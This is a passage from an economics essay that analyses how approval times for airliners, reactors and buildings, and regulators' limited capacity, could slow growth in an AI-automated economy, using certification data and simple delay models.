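The case for going around approval assumes that governments will permit anything valuable enough. Nuclear power and urban housing are the obvious counterexamples.

Shulman agrees that regulation damaged nuclear power. He told 80,000 Hours that reactors were already much safer than fossil fuels, whose pollution kills enormous numbers of people every year, but safety requirements still made them too expensive in most places. Germany and Japan turned against reactors they had already built. He attributes this to the technology's modest benefits. France gets much of its electricity from reactors at low cost, but it couldn't supply the whole world, and its power wasn't ten times cheaper than power from fossil fuels. A few permissive countries could therefore capture only a small part of what the technology offered, and no country lost the Cold War because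 it lacked civilian reactors.

Nuclear weapons had no close substitute, and the major powers either built them or relied on an ally that had. Shulman thinks an AI-run economy would combine some of that military incentive with an economic effect far greater than nuclear power's. It could also start in one region and spread to trading partners, the oceans and eventually space. By contrast, he says, genetically modified crops resemble nuclear power because one permissive country cannot realise their full value for the world.

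Housing is a harder case for this argument, because the gains from building more would be large and local. In New York and San Francisco, legal limits on building push prices to several times the cost of construction, yet the limits remain. Shulman answers that other places do build, and that the gains from more apartments are small compared with incomes 10 or 100 times higher. He adds that a country that refused such growth would risk military weakness. His account of nuclear power suggests a further difference. Many manufacturers can avoid restrictive rules by building elsewhere, since a robot factory in Dubai can export what it makes. Homes, railways and power lines have to be built where people use them, so they remain subject to local rules.

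The size of the total gain also doesn't reliably predict what a government will allow. Neighbours who object to new flats vote in the city, but many of the people who would move in don't yet. Unlike a ruler who controls a whole territory and collects its revenue, an American president cannot issue a local building permit. Shulman suggests that the revenue from an industrial boom could be so large compared with a local government's budget that officials would make a special effort to attract it. That seems plausible for a town that would get a robot factory, but less so for one that would get only the factory's power line.

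A more basic weakness is that nobody has said in advance how large a gain would make governments give way. Shulman can explain the refusals of nuclear power and housing by calling those gains too small, but he could explain almost any other refusal the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that few technologies, if any, have been capable of raising output tenfold, and that the nearest precedents are early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. The claim that governments would give way is therefore an extrapolation. It is more convincing once voters can see a hundredfold gain in a neighbouring country than in the first few years, when the gain is still a forecast.

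Growth might also make people more cautious. Wiblin suggested that after a few doublings of the economy, people would be much richer and have more to lose, so they might accept slower growth in exchange for safety. Shulman had "reasonable hope" that countries would not grow as fast as possible, and thought even enthusiasts might settle for an economy that doubled every year instead of every month. If the great powers could agree to limit the military advantages of growth, he expected a "significant slowdown". He doubted that they would restrict growth drastically, because each would fear being overtaken and voters would want the cures for disease that growth could bring. Such an agreement would be a deliberate decision to slow down, but ordinary approval rules involve no agreement between countries, so a country that wants to loosen its own can do so.

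### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that approval takes time and that advanced AI would make faster approval more valuable. They disagree on four points:

- How long approval would take. Dourado and Clancy expect long waits to persist, while Besiroglu thinks parallel tests and simulations could shorten the work behind an application.
- What a delay does to growth. Binder treats slow adoption mainly as a later start. If every new design or site has to wait, however, the delay recurs and growth itself is slower.
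- How much of the economy approval covers. Clancy finds approval requirements in many industries, but growth by copying would rely largely on designs that already have approval.
- Whether waivers and permissive countries work at scale. Shulman thinks one regulatory haven could start the process, but a haven would need chips and machine tools from abroad, and the United States and some of its partners already restrict exports of advanced AI chips.

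## How long approval takes and how many designs regulators can handle

Approval of recent airliners has taken about five to eight and a half years. The three reactor permits that the United States granted in 2026 took 16 to 23 months, but they allow only construction. These figures overstate the delay that approval causes, because the companies spent much of the time on design work and tests they needed anyway.

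| | Start | Approval | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787-8 | Application, March 2003 | August 2011 | 8 years 5 months |
| Airbus A350-900 | Application to the FAA, August 2008 | November 2014 | 6 years 3 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX 7 | First flight, March 2018 | August 2026 | 8 years 5 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX 10 | First flight, June 2021 | October 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| Boeing 777-9 | First flight, January 2020 | None yet | Almost 7 years so far |
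| NuScale reactor design | Application, December 2016 | January 2023 | 6 years 1 month |
| Kemmerer construction permit | Application, March 2024 | March 2026 | About 23 months |
| Clinch River construction permit | Application, May 2025 | September 2026 | About 16 months |
| Long Mott construction permit | Application, March 2025 | November 2026 | About 19 months |

The two 737s and the 777-9 are derivatives, meaning modified versions of an already approved design. For these three, the table counts from the first flight, but Boeing applied earlier, so the whole process took longer than the table shows.

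### Aircraft

The 787 and the A350 were new types, and most of the time between application and approval went into designing and building them. The 787 first flew more than six and a half years after Boeing applied, and the FAA certified it 20 months later. The A350 took 17 months from first flight to FAA approval. Manufacturers also choose the application date partly for tactical reasons, because it normally determines which edition of the rules the aircraft must meet. But an application for a large aircraft lapses after five years unless the FAA allows longer.

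The derivatives took much longer to get from first flight to approval, even though they reuse much of an approved design. The MAX 7 received its amended type certificate in August 2026 (Gulf Times, *Boeing’s smallest 737 Max jet finally secures FAA approval*, 2026). The MAX 10 followed in October, after nearly 1,000 test flights (Boeing, 2026). Two crashes of an earlier MAX version had led the FAA to check Boeing's work more closely. Boeing also had to redesign the engine inlets' anti-ice system, which could overheat an inlet until it broke apart.

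The 777-9 is still not certified. In September 2026, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced further delays because the aircraft's GE9X engines lacked approval, according to the German trade report *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*. The FAA certified the original GE9X in 2020, so the delay probably concerns a later change to the engine. In late November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* (2026) predicted another delay.

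### Reactors

NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, applied for a design certification at the end of 2016. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017, and its staff finished the technical review in August 2020, after about 41 months. But a design certification is legally a regulation, so the NRC then had to propose a rule, collect public comments and vote, which took another 29 months. NuScale says the application cost more than $500 million.

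NuScale no longer wanted to sell the design by the time the NRC certified it. The company had raised the output of each reactor from 50 to 77 megawatts and applied again. The NRC approved the new version in May 2025, 22 months after accepting the application. Dourado's argument fits this case well because the design improved faster than the NRC could approve it.

The 2026 permits came faster. The first went to TerraPower for a 345-megawatt reactor cooled by liquid sodium at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC accepted the application in May 2024 and planned a 27-month review. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor* (2026), the staff finished their safety evaluation on 1 December 2025, and the hearing and the commissioners' vote took another three months. Reports that the review took 18 months leave out the hearing and vote.

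In September the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, received a construction permit for a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River. The review took 14 months, four fewer than planned, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). But TVA already had an early site permit, which the NRC had granted in 2019 after more than three years of review, and the reactor builds on an older design that the NRC had certified. The 14 months therefore covered only part of the work that a new design on a new site would need.

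The Long Mott permit, issued in November, allows four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas. The NRC kept to an 18-month schedule, counted from when it accepted the application, but Dow hasn't decided whether to build. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and the plant would start up in the early 2030s. TVA hasn't announced a construction date either, and both companies' plans now depend more on money and engineering than on the NRC.

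All three projects still need an operating licence before they can load fuel.

#### The 2025 order and the new rules

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) required the NRC to set an 18-month limit for deciding on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and a one-year limit for deciding whether an existing reactor can keep running. The NRC must set shorter limits where it can, and may pause the time limit only if the applicant is at fault. All three of the 2026 projects used the two-step process, so a second 18-month review may follow the first, although the company can build while the NRC considers the operating licence.

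The order also gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. By then it had adopted several changes:

- Part 53, the new set of licensing rules, took effect in April. An NRC official expects it to bring approvals within 18 months and to cut the cost of an application by half or more, according to the American Nuclear Society (ANS) in ANS's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.
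- Fee caps took effect in August. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order uses the caps to enforce deadlines, since the agency cannot bill for hours beyond the cap. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* notes that the NRC left the deadlines themselves to a later rule.
- A rule completed in October lets applicants use test data from demonstration reactors run under the Energy and War Departments. This partly answers Dourado's complaint that developers can't learn from a prototype before they seek a full licence.
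- Another October rule covers hearings, in which opponents can challenge an application. Hearings often took years and began only after the staff had finished their review. They will now run alongside it, and the NRC aims to finish most within about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
- In November the NRC announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new kinds of design and important safety questions, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported.

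The NRC projects that licensing and deploying the smallest reactors under the proposed Part 57 would take 6 to 12 months, according to ANS's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework*.

Most of these changes came too late to explain the faster reviews. The NRC reviewed the novel Kemmerer reactor much faster than it had planned, and the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for more nuclear power, points out that this happened without major changes to the regulations. It credits the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law that told the NRC to work efficiently and not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Clancy expects regulation to adapt slowly because democratic lawmaking is slow, but here a new mission and political pressure seem to have had an effect within two years.

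### Buildings

Factory permits can be quick. Texas law gives a city 45 days to grant or refuse a building permit, or to explain in writing why it has done neither. The International Building Code also lets officials approve the foundations before the owner has submitted drawings for the rest of the building, so construction can start while design continues. At the slow end, a California state review in 2023 found that housing projects in San Francisco took an average of 523 days to get planning approval and another 605 days to get building permits. Those figures are for housing in an unusually restrictive city, so they are weak evidence of how long a factory on industrial land would take to approve.

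Large factories may also need environmental approval, which can take longer than the building permit. Tesla applied to build its car factory near Berlin around the end of 2019 and received full approval in March 2022. While it waited, it built the plant under 19 provisional permits, at the risk of having to tear it down. The factory opened less than three weeks after the final approval, so the wait of more than two years delayed production by much less than two years.

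New building products take longer to gain general acceptance. An evaluation report usually takes several months to a year if the ICC Evaluation Service already has criteria for that kind of product. If it has none, it must first write them and hold a public hearing.

Changing the code itself takes even longer. The International Code Council publishes a new edition every three years, and states and cities adopt it later, sometimes by several years. A committee began studying tall timber buildings in 2016, the council's members approved its proposals by early 2019, and the 2021 edition allowed timber buildings of up to 18 storeys. Some states adopted the new provisions early, but others were still using older editions several years later. A builder can ask a local official to accept an alternative in the meantime, so the code cycle delays the routine use of a new method more than its first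 use.

### The delay that approval adds

A careful manufacturer would test a new aircraft even if no law required it. The delay that approval adds is therefore only the part of the wait that such a manufacturer would have avoided:

$$D = \max(0,\; A - W)$$

Here $A$ is the time until approval, and $W$ is the time the company would have needed anyway for design, testing and preparation, both counted from the same starting date. If the company's own work takes longer than approval, the added delay is zero.

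The MAX 10 waited 64 months from its first flight to its approval. The 787, a completely new aircraft, needed 20 months, so 20 months is a generous allowance for careful flight tests. The MAX 10's wait exceeded that allowance by 44 months.

Part of this time went into redesigning the engine anti-ice system. In January 2024 Boeing withdrew a request to sell the MAX 7 with the old system and committed to a redesign, which the MAX 10 needed too. Approval of the MAX 10 came 33 months later. If a careful manufacturer would have waited for the redesign anyway, approval added only about 11 months. But MAX 8s and MAX 9s with the same fault kept carrying passengers under a rule that limited pilots' use of the system. A manufacturer might reasonably have sold the MAX 10 on those terms, in which case all 44 months count. Approval therefore added between one and four years, depending mainly on how one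 judges this fault.

Approval has added at most 23 months to the Kemmerer reactor project so far, the time from application to permit. It would have added that much only if TerraPower had been ready to start nuclear construction on the day it applied, but the company began the non-nuclear work in June 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. TerraPower had also separated the reactor from the buildings that store heat and generate electricity, which the NRC does not license. If the site needed a year of preparation, TerraPower could have started nuclear construction in June 2025 if no permit had been required, so waiting for the March 2026 permit added nine months.

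That estimate leaves out the time before the application. TerraPower spent years in discussions with the NRC before applying, according to ANS's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. Much of that effort would have gone into safety analysis that any careful developer needs. The rest went into presenting the analysis in the form the NRC requires, and counting that time would raise the estimate. The operating licence could also add time, but only if the NRC decides on it after the plant is otherwise ready.

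The added delay would grow if AI sped up the company's own work. If robots could prepare the Kemmerer site in three months instead of twelve, nuclear construction could have begun in September 2024. The permit would then have added 18 months instead of nine, even though the NRC took just as long. This supports Dourado's view that approval matters more as everything else speeds up. However, the added delay can never exceed the total wait for the permit.

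AI could also shorten the wait, since much of it consists of questions from the regulator and answers from the company. A company with AI engineers could answer in hours and submit fewer calculations that need correcting. That would not shorten flight tests or public comment periods.

### How many applications regulators can decide

The figures so far describe how long one applicant waits. When many companies apply at once, the wait also depends on approval capacity, which is the number of applications a regulator can decide in a year. An 18-month limit is a fixed delay, the same however many companies apply, only while capacity keeps up with applications.

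Building departments have the most capacity because there are so many of them. About 20,000 American localities issue building permits, and together they approve roughly 1.5 million new homes a year. Building ten times as many factories would barely increase the national total. It could still overwhelm the building department of a small town where many of them were built, though some states let builders hire private reviewers when the local department is slow.

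The FAA's aircraft certification service has had roughly 1,300 to 1,500 staff in recent years. It approves hundreds of modifications a year but only a handful of airliner designs, including derivatives of existing ones. It relies on manufacturers' own employees to check much of the work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees in 2019, supervised by about 45 FAA staff. That year the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take the agency roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Delegation lets capacity grow with the industry, but only as far as the FAA trusts the manufacturers, and the 737 MAX crashes reduced that trust.

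The NRC issued three construction permits for power reactors in 2026, after issuing none for almost a decade. Few companies applied, so these numbers don't show how many permits it could have issued. Between 1954 and 1978, when safety rules were simpler, the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, or more than five a year, according to the executive order. In March, an NRC official told the press that Kemmerer was the seventh advanced reactor design the agency had reviewed in recent years, and that all seven reviews had finished on time or early (Cowboy State Daily, *Full Speed Ahead*, 2026).

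The NRC has roughly 2,800 employees, most of whom do not review new reactors. Its 2026 budget is $971.5 million, up only about 3%, according to ANS's *NRC news*. The executive order calls for job cuts at the agency but allows the teams that license new reactors to grow. In 2026 the NRC also created an Office of Advanced Reactors.

The NRC might not be able to sustain its 2026 speed-up if it received ten times as many applications. If 30 arrived in one year and it could still decide only three a year, the last applicant would wait ten years. To decide all 30 within 18 months, the NRC would have to decide 20 a year, almost seven times its 2026 rate.

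The NRC's workload depends on how many of the applications are for new designs. If all 30 were, it would face ten times the work of 2026. If only three were, and the other 27 were for copies that each took a tenth of the effort, the total would equal 5.7 full reviews, less than twice the 2026 workload. A tenth is an optimistic guess, since each new site needs its own study, but the industry is moving toward repeating designs. In September 2026, Blue Energy submitted the first part of an application to build the Clinch River reactor design in Texas. Part 57 would go further by letting a single application cover many small reactors.

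A rapid industrial boom might produce fewer copies of each design, because AI engineers would keep improving the designs. Developers would have to choose between building an approved design and waiting for approval of a better one. NuScale chose the better design and went through a second review.

The NRC could receive many more applications well before it had the money to hire more reviewers, and new reviewers need time to learn the job. By law, the agency must recover nearly all of its budget from fees, with some exceptions, so more applications bring in more revenue. But Congress still sets the budget each year. Developers of advanced reactors also pay only $154 an hour for much of the work, compared with the standard rate of $337, and the new caps limit what the agency can charge for each review.

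AI could let regulators review more designs without more staff. The executive order directs the government to use emerging technologies to speed up the testing and approval of reactors. If AI systems checked most of the calculations, the NRC's experts could concentrate on the few questions that remained in dispute. This could plausibly multiply the number of technical reviews the NRC completes, but public hearings and the commissioners' votes would still take up people's time.

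The three permits of 2026 are weak evidence of how the NRC would handle many applications at once. All were for prominent projects with strong political support, and the NRC could give each one close attention. They show that it can review a few reactors in under two years each, whereas NuScale's first design took about six. A better test will come when dozens of ordinary applications arrive together.

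## What a delay does to a growth rate

The growth lost to an 18-month wait depends on how fast the economy would otherwise have grown. An economy that doubles every 23 years loses little while it waits for a factory permit, but one that doubles every year could have nearly tripled in that time. Calculating the loss therefore requires an estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow with no approval requirements.

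### Growth without approval

Binder makes the most detailed estimate in the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which show what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore, coal and electricity, and factory builders buy concrete, steel and machinery. Other official data show what equipment and buildings each industry holds and how quickly they wear out. He can use these figures to calculate how much of each product the economy has to make in order to expand production of all of them.

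Binder then assumes that robots and AI replace every worker and that the economy reinvests all its output, so nobody consumes anything. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix of industries that can expand fastest. In that mix, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% in the United States today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1%.

Replacing the workers is cheap. Binder assumes that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can do the mental work of more than a hundred people. With robots at $30,000 each, robot manufacturing and data centres together make up only about 2% of output.

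The maximum growth rate is 0.79 a year if plants run around the clock, with pauses for maintenance. This rate compounds continuously, so output rises by 120% in a year and doubles in under 11 months. On the same scale, explosive growth of 30% a year is a rate of 0.26. The maximum falls to 0.56 if plants keep today's hours, and to 0.46 if they run around the clock but robots and computing cost ten times as much.

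Binder also lowers the 0.79 to 0.70 for costlier mining and energy, then to 0.59 for ordinary construction times. If people also consume part of the output, his illustrative figure is 0.32, or 38% a year. That is still explosive growth, but small further delays could bring it below that level.

The method has worked well over shorter periods. Binder notes that Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed it, used his tables in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But Leontief was forecasting an economy much like the one in his tables, whereas Binder's economy has no workers and 16 times today's share of machinery.

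### The waiting time that Binder leaves out

Binder allows for the time it takes to build new capital. If buildings and other structures come into use a year after the builder commits the materials, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.60. If they take two years, it falls to 0.49. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish a factory in three to six months. The lag between committing materials and using the building averages only about half the building time, because the builder commits materials throughout construction.

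An approval that comes after construction gets no such discount, since the whole factory stands idle until it arrives.

Binder measures building times from the start of construction, so they leave out any earlier wait for a permit. In later calculations he gives each industry its own lag and includes a fast case in which he assumes AI eliminates all regulatory time. He also excludes the long order backlogs for aircraft, turbines and transformers, because time spent waiting in a queue is not building time.

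Both choices make sense for someone who wants to know what engineering allows. But Dourado and Besiroglu disagree about whether approval times would shrink, so growth rates from the fast case can't settle their dispute.

### A fixed delay on all new capital

A delay lowers the growth rate only if it recurs with each new round of machines.

Suppose the capital in use, $K$, produces new capital at a rate of $aK$ a year, and every new machine or building then waits $T$ years for approval before it can work. The capital that enters service today is what the economy produced $T$ years ago, when it was smaller:

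$$\frac{dK}{dt} = a\,K(t-T)$$

If the economy grows steadily at a rate $g$, its capital $T$ years ago was $e^{-gT}$ times what it is now. Therefore

$$g = a\,e^{-gT}$$

$a$ is the growth rate without any delay. The unknown $g$ appears on both sides because a faster-growing economy loses more by waiting. Binder uses an equation of the same form to explain the effect of construction lags. With his figure of 0.788 for $a$, the equation gives the following results.

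| Delay on all new capital | Growth rate $g$ | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 120% | 0.9 years |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 62% | 1.4 years |
| 3 years | 0.31 | 36% | 2.2 years |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 27% | 2.9 years |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 17% | 4.3 years |

The equation agrees well with Binder's full model where the two can be compared. For a half-year lag on both structures and equipment, the model gives 0.58 and the equation gives 0.59. The equation assumes that companies can replace worn-out machines without a new wait. If they had to wait for replacements too, growth would be somewhat slower than the table suggests.

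The first year of delay lowers the growth rate the most, by 0.30, while lengthening the delay from five years to ten lowers it by only 0.08. Binder estimates that at today's interest rates, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of capital. In an economy growing at 0.79 a year, the same wait would multiply that cost almost fivefold. As growth slows, waiting adds less to the cost of capital, so even a very long delay doesn't stop growth.

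Growth drops below 30% a year when the delay reaches about 4.2 years. Recent American reactor permits took less than half that long, but recent airliners took longer. Reducing growth to 3% a year would take a delay of about 111 years on every piece of new capital. So a fixed delay could plausibly prevent explosive growth, but it could hardly keep growth at its usual rate if the rest of Binder's model were right.

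The 4.2-year threshold is sensitive to the other assumptions. If people consume half of output, $a$ is half as large and the threshold falls to about a year and a half. Starting from Binder's rate of 0.32, which includes all his deductions, the threshold is an extra delay of less than a year. Binder thinks reinvesting only half is a cautious assumption, because countries and companies that reinvested less would fall behind their rivals. That seems right for an arms race but less certain for a rich democracy whose voters want houses and medical care.

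Other changes would raise the threshold. If plants never stopped, Binder's maximum would be 1.26 and the threshold about six years. He also estimates that redesigning production methods for robots would bring the maximum to between 1 and 2, which would put the threshold between five and eight years.

However, better machines raise growth less when approval is slow. Without a delay, doubling $a$ doubles the growth rate. With a five-year delay on everything, doubling $a$ raises the rate only from 0.24 to 0.32. This supports Dourado's claim that AI's technical progress would run into legal obstacles, but only if AI made no progress on those obstacles.

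Binder said in his Forethought interview that output could double in about a year even with heavy regulation. At his growth rate of 0.79, this holds only if the regulation delays capital by well under a year or affects little of it. A one-year wait for all capital would lengthen the doubling time from under 11 months to 17, and a five-year wait would lengthen it to almost three years. With improved production methods, output could still double in about a year despite somewhat longer waits.

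### Delays that vary between projects

In practice some applicants get an answer much sooner than others. In an appendix to their review, Erdil and Besiroglu model a delay of this smoother kind, although they have slow investment in mind and not approval. Investment $I$ moves gradually towards the amount the economy can afford:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \eta\,(aK - I)$$

The parameter $\eta$ measures how quickly investment responds, and $1/\eta$ is the average delay. Writing $T$ for that average, the long-run growth rate is

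$$g = \frac{-1+\sqrt{1+4aT}}{2T}$$

With Binder's $a$, growth is 0.31, or 36% a year, if delays vary between projects but average five years, compared with 27% if every project waits exactly five years. Growth is faster with varying delays because some capital starts work almost at once, and what it produces compounds while the rest is still waiting. Growth falls below 30% a year only when the average delay exceeds about 7.6 years.

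Real approval times probably lie between those in the two models. Waits vary, but hardly any applicant for a reactor licence or a type certificate gets an answer in the first few weeks, as some would in the smoothed model. For approvals with a long minimum wait, the fixed-delay equation is the better guide.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the effect of delay on growth "can be safely ignored". In their example the average delay equals $1/a$, and growth falls to about 62% of what it would have been. They argue that this matters less than the uncertainty about how productive an automated economy would be and how much it would save. That is fair for a rough forecast. But in the same example, an economy that would have grown at a rate of 0.30 (about 35% a year) grows at 0.19 (about 20% a year), which is very fast but no longer explosive.

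### A delay on part of the economy

Not everything needs approval. If a share $s$ of new capital has to wait, and nothing can replace it, the equation becomes

$$g\left[(1-s) + s\,e^{gT}\right] = a$$

The bracket is the amount of output the economy must set aside for each unit of capital that enters service now. Capital that needs no approval counts once. The rest must be finished $T$ years before it can start work, so the economy must already be making enough for the larger size it will have reached by then. The table gives the results for a five-year delay.

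| Share of new capital that waits five years | Growth rate $g$ | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 | 89% |
| 5% | 0.50 | 65% |
| 10% | 0.44 | 55% |
| 20% | 0.37 | 45% |
| 49% | 0.30 | 34% |
| 100% | 0.24 | 27% |

If only 1% of capital had to wait five years before it could be used, the growth rate would fall by about a fifth. The economy would grow 24-fold during the wait, so it would have to build 24 times as much of that capital as it currently needed. But growth would stay above 30% a year even if about half of all capital had to wait.

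The 49% row roughly describes a case where all structures are delayed and no equipment is, since Binder finds that the two have about equal weight in the fastest-growing economy. The equation slightly overstates the harm in such cases. For a two-year lag on structures, it gives 0.46, while Binder's full model gives 0.49, probably because industries that need fewer buildings can contribute more of the growth.

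Delays have these effects on growth only if nothing can replace the delayed capital. Using costs projected for 2030, Binder estimates that a fully electrified economy could grow at 0.50 a year on nuclear power and at 0.45 on solar panels with batteries. If licensing delayed reactors for years, companies could build solar farms instead, and the growth rate would fall by only a tenth. His solar estimate includes four hours of battery storage, which is too little to run factories through the night, so the real gap is probably larger. It would still be far smaller than the loss from leaving factories without power.

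A substitute therefore limits the economy's loss to the cost of the delay or the cost of the substitute, whichever is less. The figures for small shares apply to the worst case, in which a machine or building is both essential and slow to approve.

### When a wait costs less

The fixed-delay equation assumes that all the capital has been paid for before the wait begins and sits idle until it ends. This is right for a finished aircraft that cannot yet carry passengers. But many permits come before construction, when a company may have paid only for drawings and an option on some land. It can use the rest of its money elsewhere while it waits.

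Such a company can also apply for approval of each factory five years before it wants to build. A five-year wait then delays its first factories but need not slow the later ones. Growth is then delayed only once, which is the effect Binder assumes slow adoption would have.

This works less well when applying is expensive. The equation for a partly delayed economy also covers this case if $s$ is the fraction of a project's cost that the company must pay before the wait begins. With 5% paid in advance and a five-year wait, growth is 0.50 a year instead of 0.79. When growth is that fast, even modest early spending on land, engineering and legal work is costly, because the money could have gone into machines that were already multiplying.

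Applying early also requires foresight. At 0.79 a year, the economy grows 51-fold in five years. To avoid any slowdown from a five-year wait, companies would have to apply now for 51 times as many factories as they are building. Few would do so at the start of a boom, when most people still doubted that it would last. The designs might also be out of date by the time the permits arrived, as happened with NuScale's first reactor.

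Approval delays would matter less because the boom would start slowly. Binder expects that once AI could do all human work, electricity generation would take about four years to double, and only two more to double again. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, so it would first have to build up the industries that make machines. Companies that applied for permits in the first year could receive them before they had the equipment to use them.

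Product certification causes another kind of delay, in which factories can keep making the approved design while a regulator studies a better one. Suppose new machines would raise the economy's growth rate from 0.79 to 1.2 a year, but approval takes two years. During those two years the economy grows about fivefold instead of elevenfold. It then grows at 1.2 a year but stays about eight months behind where it would have been without the delay.

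If better designs keep arriving, the economy always uses technology that is two years old. Growth at any date is then roughly what it could have been two years earlier. This may mean much slower growth at a time of rapid progress, but growth continues and can still accelerate.

All this assumes that an approved design already exists. If a new kind of robot has no approved predecessor, factories have nothing to copy while they wait for its approval, and everything that depends on it is held up. This happens once for each kind of machine. The same delay can occur at any time if an accident leads a regulator to withdraw approval of a design already in wide use.

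### When applications outgrow the regulator

If each new factory or power plant needs its own permit, a regulator in an exponentially growing economy would eventually receive more applications than it could process.

Take an invented regulator that uses only an eighth of its approval capacity. Every permit covers one factory, the factories are all the same size, and the economy can't expand without them. If output grows at 0.79 a year, applications double along with it, and the regulator reaches its limit after three doublings, or about 2.6 years. From then on it approves the same number of factories every year. If capital was $K_0$ when the regulator reached its limit and the economy was growing at a rate $g$, then $t$ years later capital is

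$$K(t) = K_0\,(1 + g\,t)$$

This growth is linear, so the economy adds the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Capital rises by 79% in the first year at the limit, 44% in the second, 31% in the third, 23% in the fourth and about 10% in the tenth. By then, capital is about nine times what it was when the regulator reached its limit, compared with about 2,600 times if there had been no limit.

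In the long run, a capacity limit is therefore worse than even a very long fixed delay. An economy in which all capital waited ten years would keep growing by 17% a year. If it started at the same size as an economy with a capacity limit, it would be larger after about 17 years. But the capacity limit would not be noticeable at first, because the regulator would approve everything on time for the first 2.6 years.

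Hiring more reviewers would help only briefly. Ten times as many would allow 3.3 more doublings, which take less than three years at this speed. To avoid becoming the constraint again, the regulator would have to grow as fast as the economy. If its capacity grew by 10% a year, the number of new factories would eventually grow by 10% a year too, and so would everything that depended on them.

Output can grow without a matching rise in the number of approvals. If the average factory doubled in size whenever the economy did, the number of applications would stay the same, although a larger factory might take longer to review. A single permit could also cover an industrial park with hundreds of plants. Type certificates allow the most output per approval, since they put no limit on the number of copies. Regulators' limited capacity is therefore mainly a danger for site permits, and for product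 certification when AI engineers produce new designs faster than a regulator can examine them.

Substitutes also help here, but only if different offices approve them. If solar farms, factories and power lines all need permits from the same county, switching between them doesn't shorten the queue.

### AI reviewers and human signatures

AI systems could, in principle, expand a regulator's capacity as fast as the economy grew. The economy would produce more computers every year, so the regulator could run more AI reviewers. If the law also let these systems make the decisions, the number of approvals would have no fixed limit.

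If a human had to sign each decision, staff time would again limit how many applications could be decided. Suppose a review takes 2,000 hours of staff time and AI takes over all but 20 of them. The same staff can then decide 100 times as many applications, which allows 6.6 further doublings, or almost six years of growth at 0.79 a year. Cutting the human part to one hour would let the staff handle 2,000 times as many applications as at the start, but would add less than four more years.

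The regulator could also hire more people to sign approvals. Automation would free many people for this work, and a country could train far more reviewers than it employs today. But the population barely grows, so human reviewers could not keep up for long with an economy that doubled every year.

Shorter human reviews are also weaker safeguards. Someone who spends 20 hours on a reactor application may notice a flaw that the AI reviewer missed, while a one-minute review mostly adds legal responsibility. A government that keeps the human signature as a safeguard has to decide how long each review should take, and that decision sets the limit on how many applications it can approve.

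Signatures stop limiting growth if people sign for designs or general rules instead of individual sites. One official could approve a design that factories copy a million times, or a rule that lets AI inspectors clear every site that meets stated conditions. The general licences that the NRC has been told to consider for small reactors would work similarly, with or without AI. If a person still has to sign for every factory, AI reviewers can postpone the limit for several years, but growth eventually becomes linear.

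## How much output and investment needs approval

Aircraft, reactors and medical devices together make up roughly 1% of American output and less than 4% of private investment. Buildings and other structures make up about 38% of private investment, so estimates of how much of the economy needs approval depend mainly on whether building permits count as approval.

No official statistic directly measures how much output and investment needs approval. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, sorts spending by type of product, not by whether someone had to approve it. The Food and Drug Administration reports that the products it oversees account for about 21 cents of every dollar American consumers spend. But much of that money goes on food, which companies can usually sell without the agency's prior approval. The regulated share of the economy is therefore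 much larger than the share that needs approval.

### The shares in 2025

American GDP was $30.8 trillion in 2025, and private fixed investment was $5.4 trillion, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). Fixed investment is spending on things that last, such as buildings, machines, software and research.

| | Share of GDP | Share of private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|
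| Aircraft | About 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Medical devices | About 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Nuclear power | 0.2% to 0.3% | Close to zero |
| Construction | 4.4% | 38% |

The investment figure for aircraft, $72.8 billion, comes from BEA's *Private fixed investment in equipment and software*. Nearly all of it bought copies of designs that regulators had already approved, so little of it had to wait for a new type certificate. The output figure is a rough estimate for the whole aerospace industry, including missiles and military aircraft, which don't need FAA approval.

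Medical devices are harder to count. BEA records $134.3 billion of investment in "medical equipment and instruments", which includes many simple products that are exempt from review before sale. The figure leaves out implants and disposable supplies because hospitals use them up instead of keeping them as equipment. The output share is again a rough estimate.

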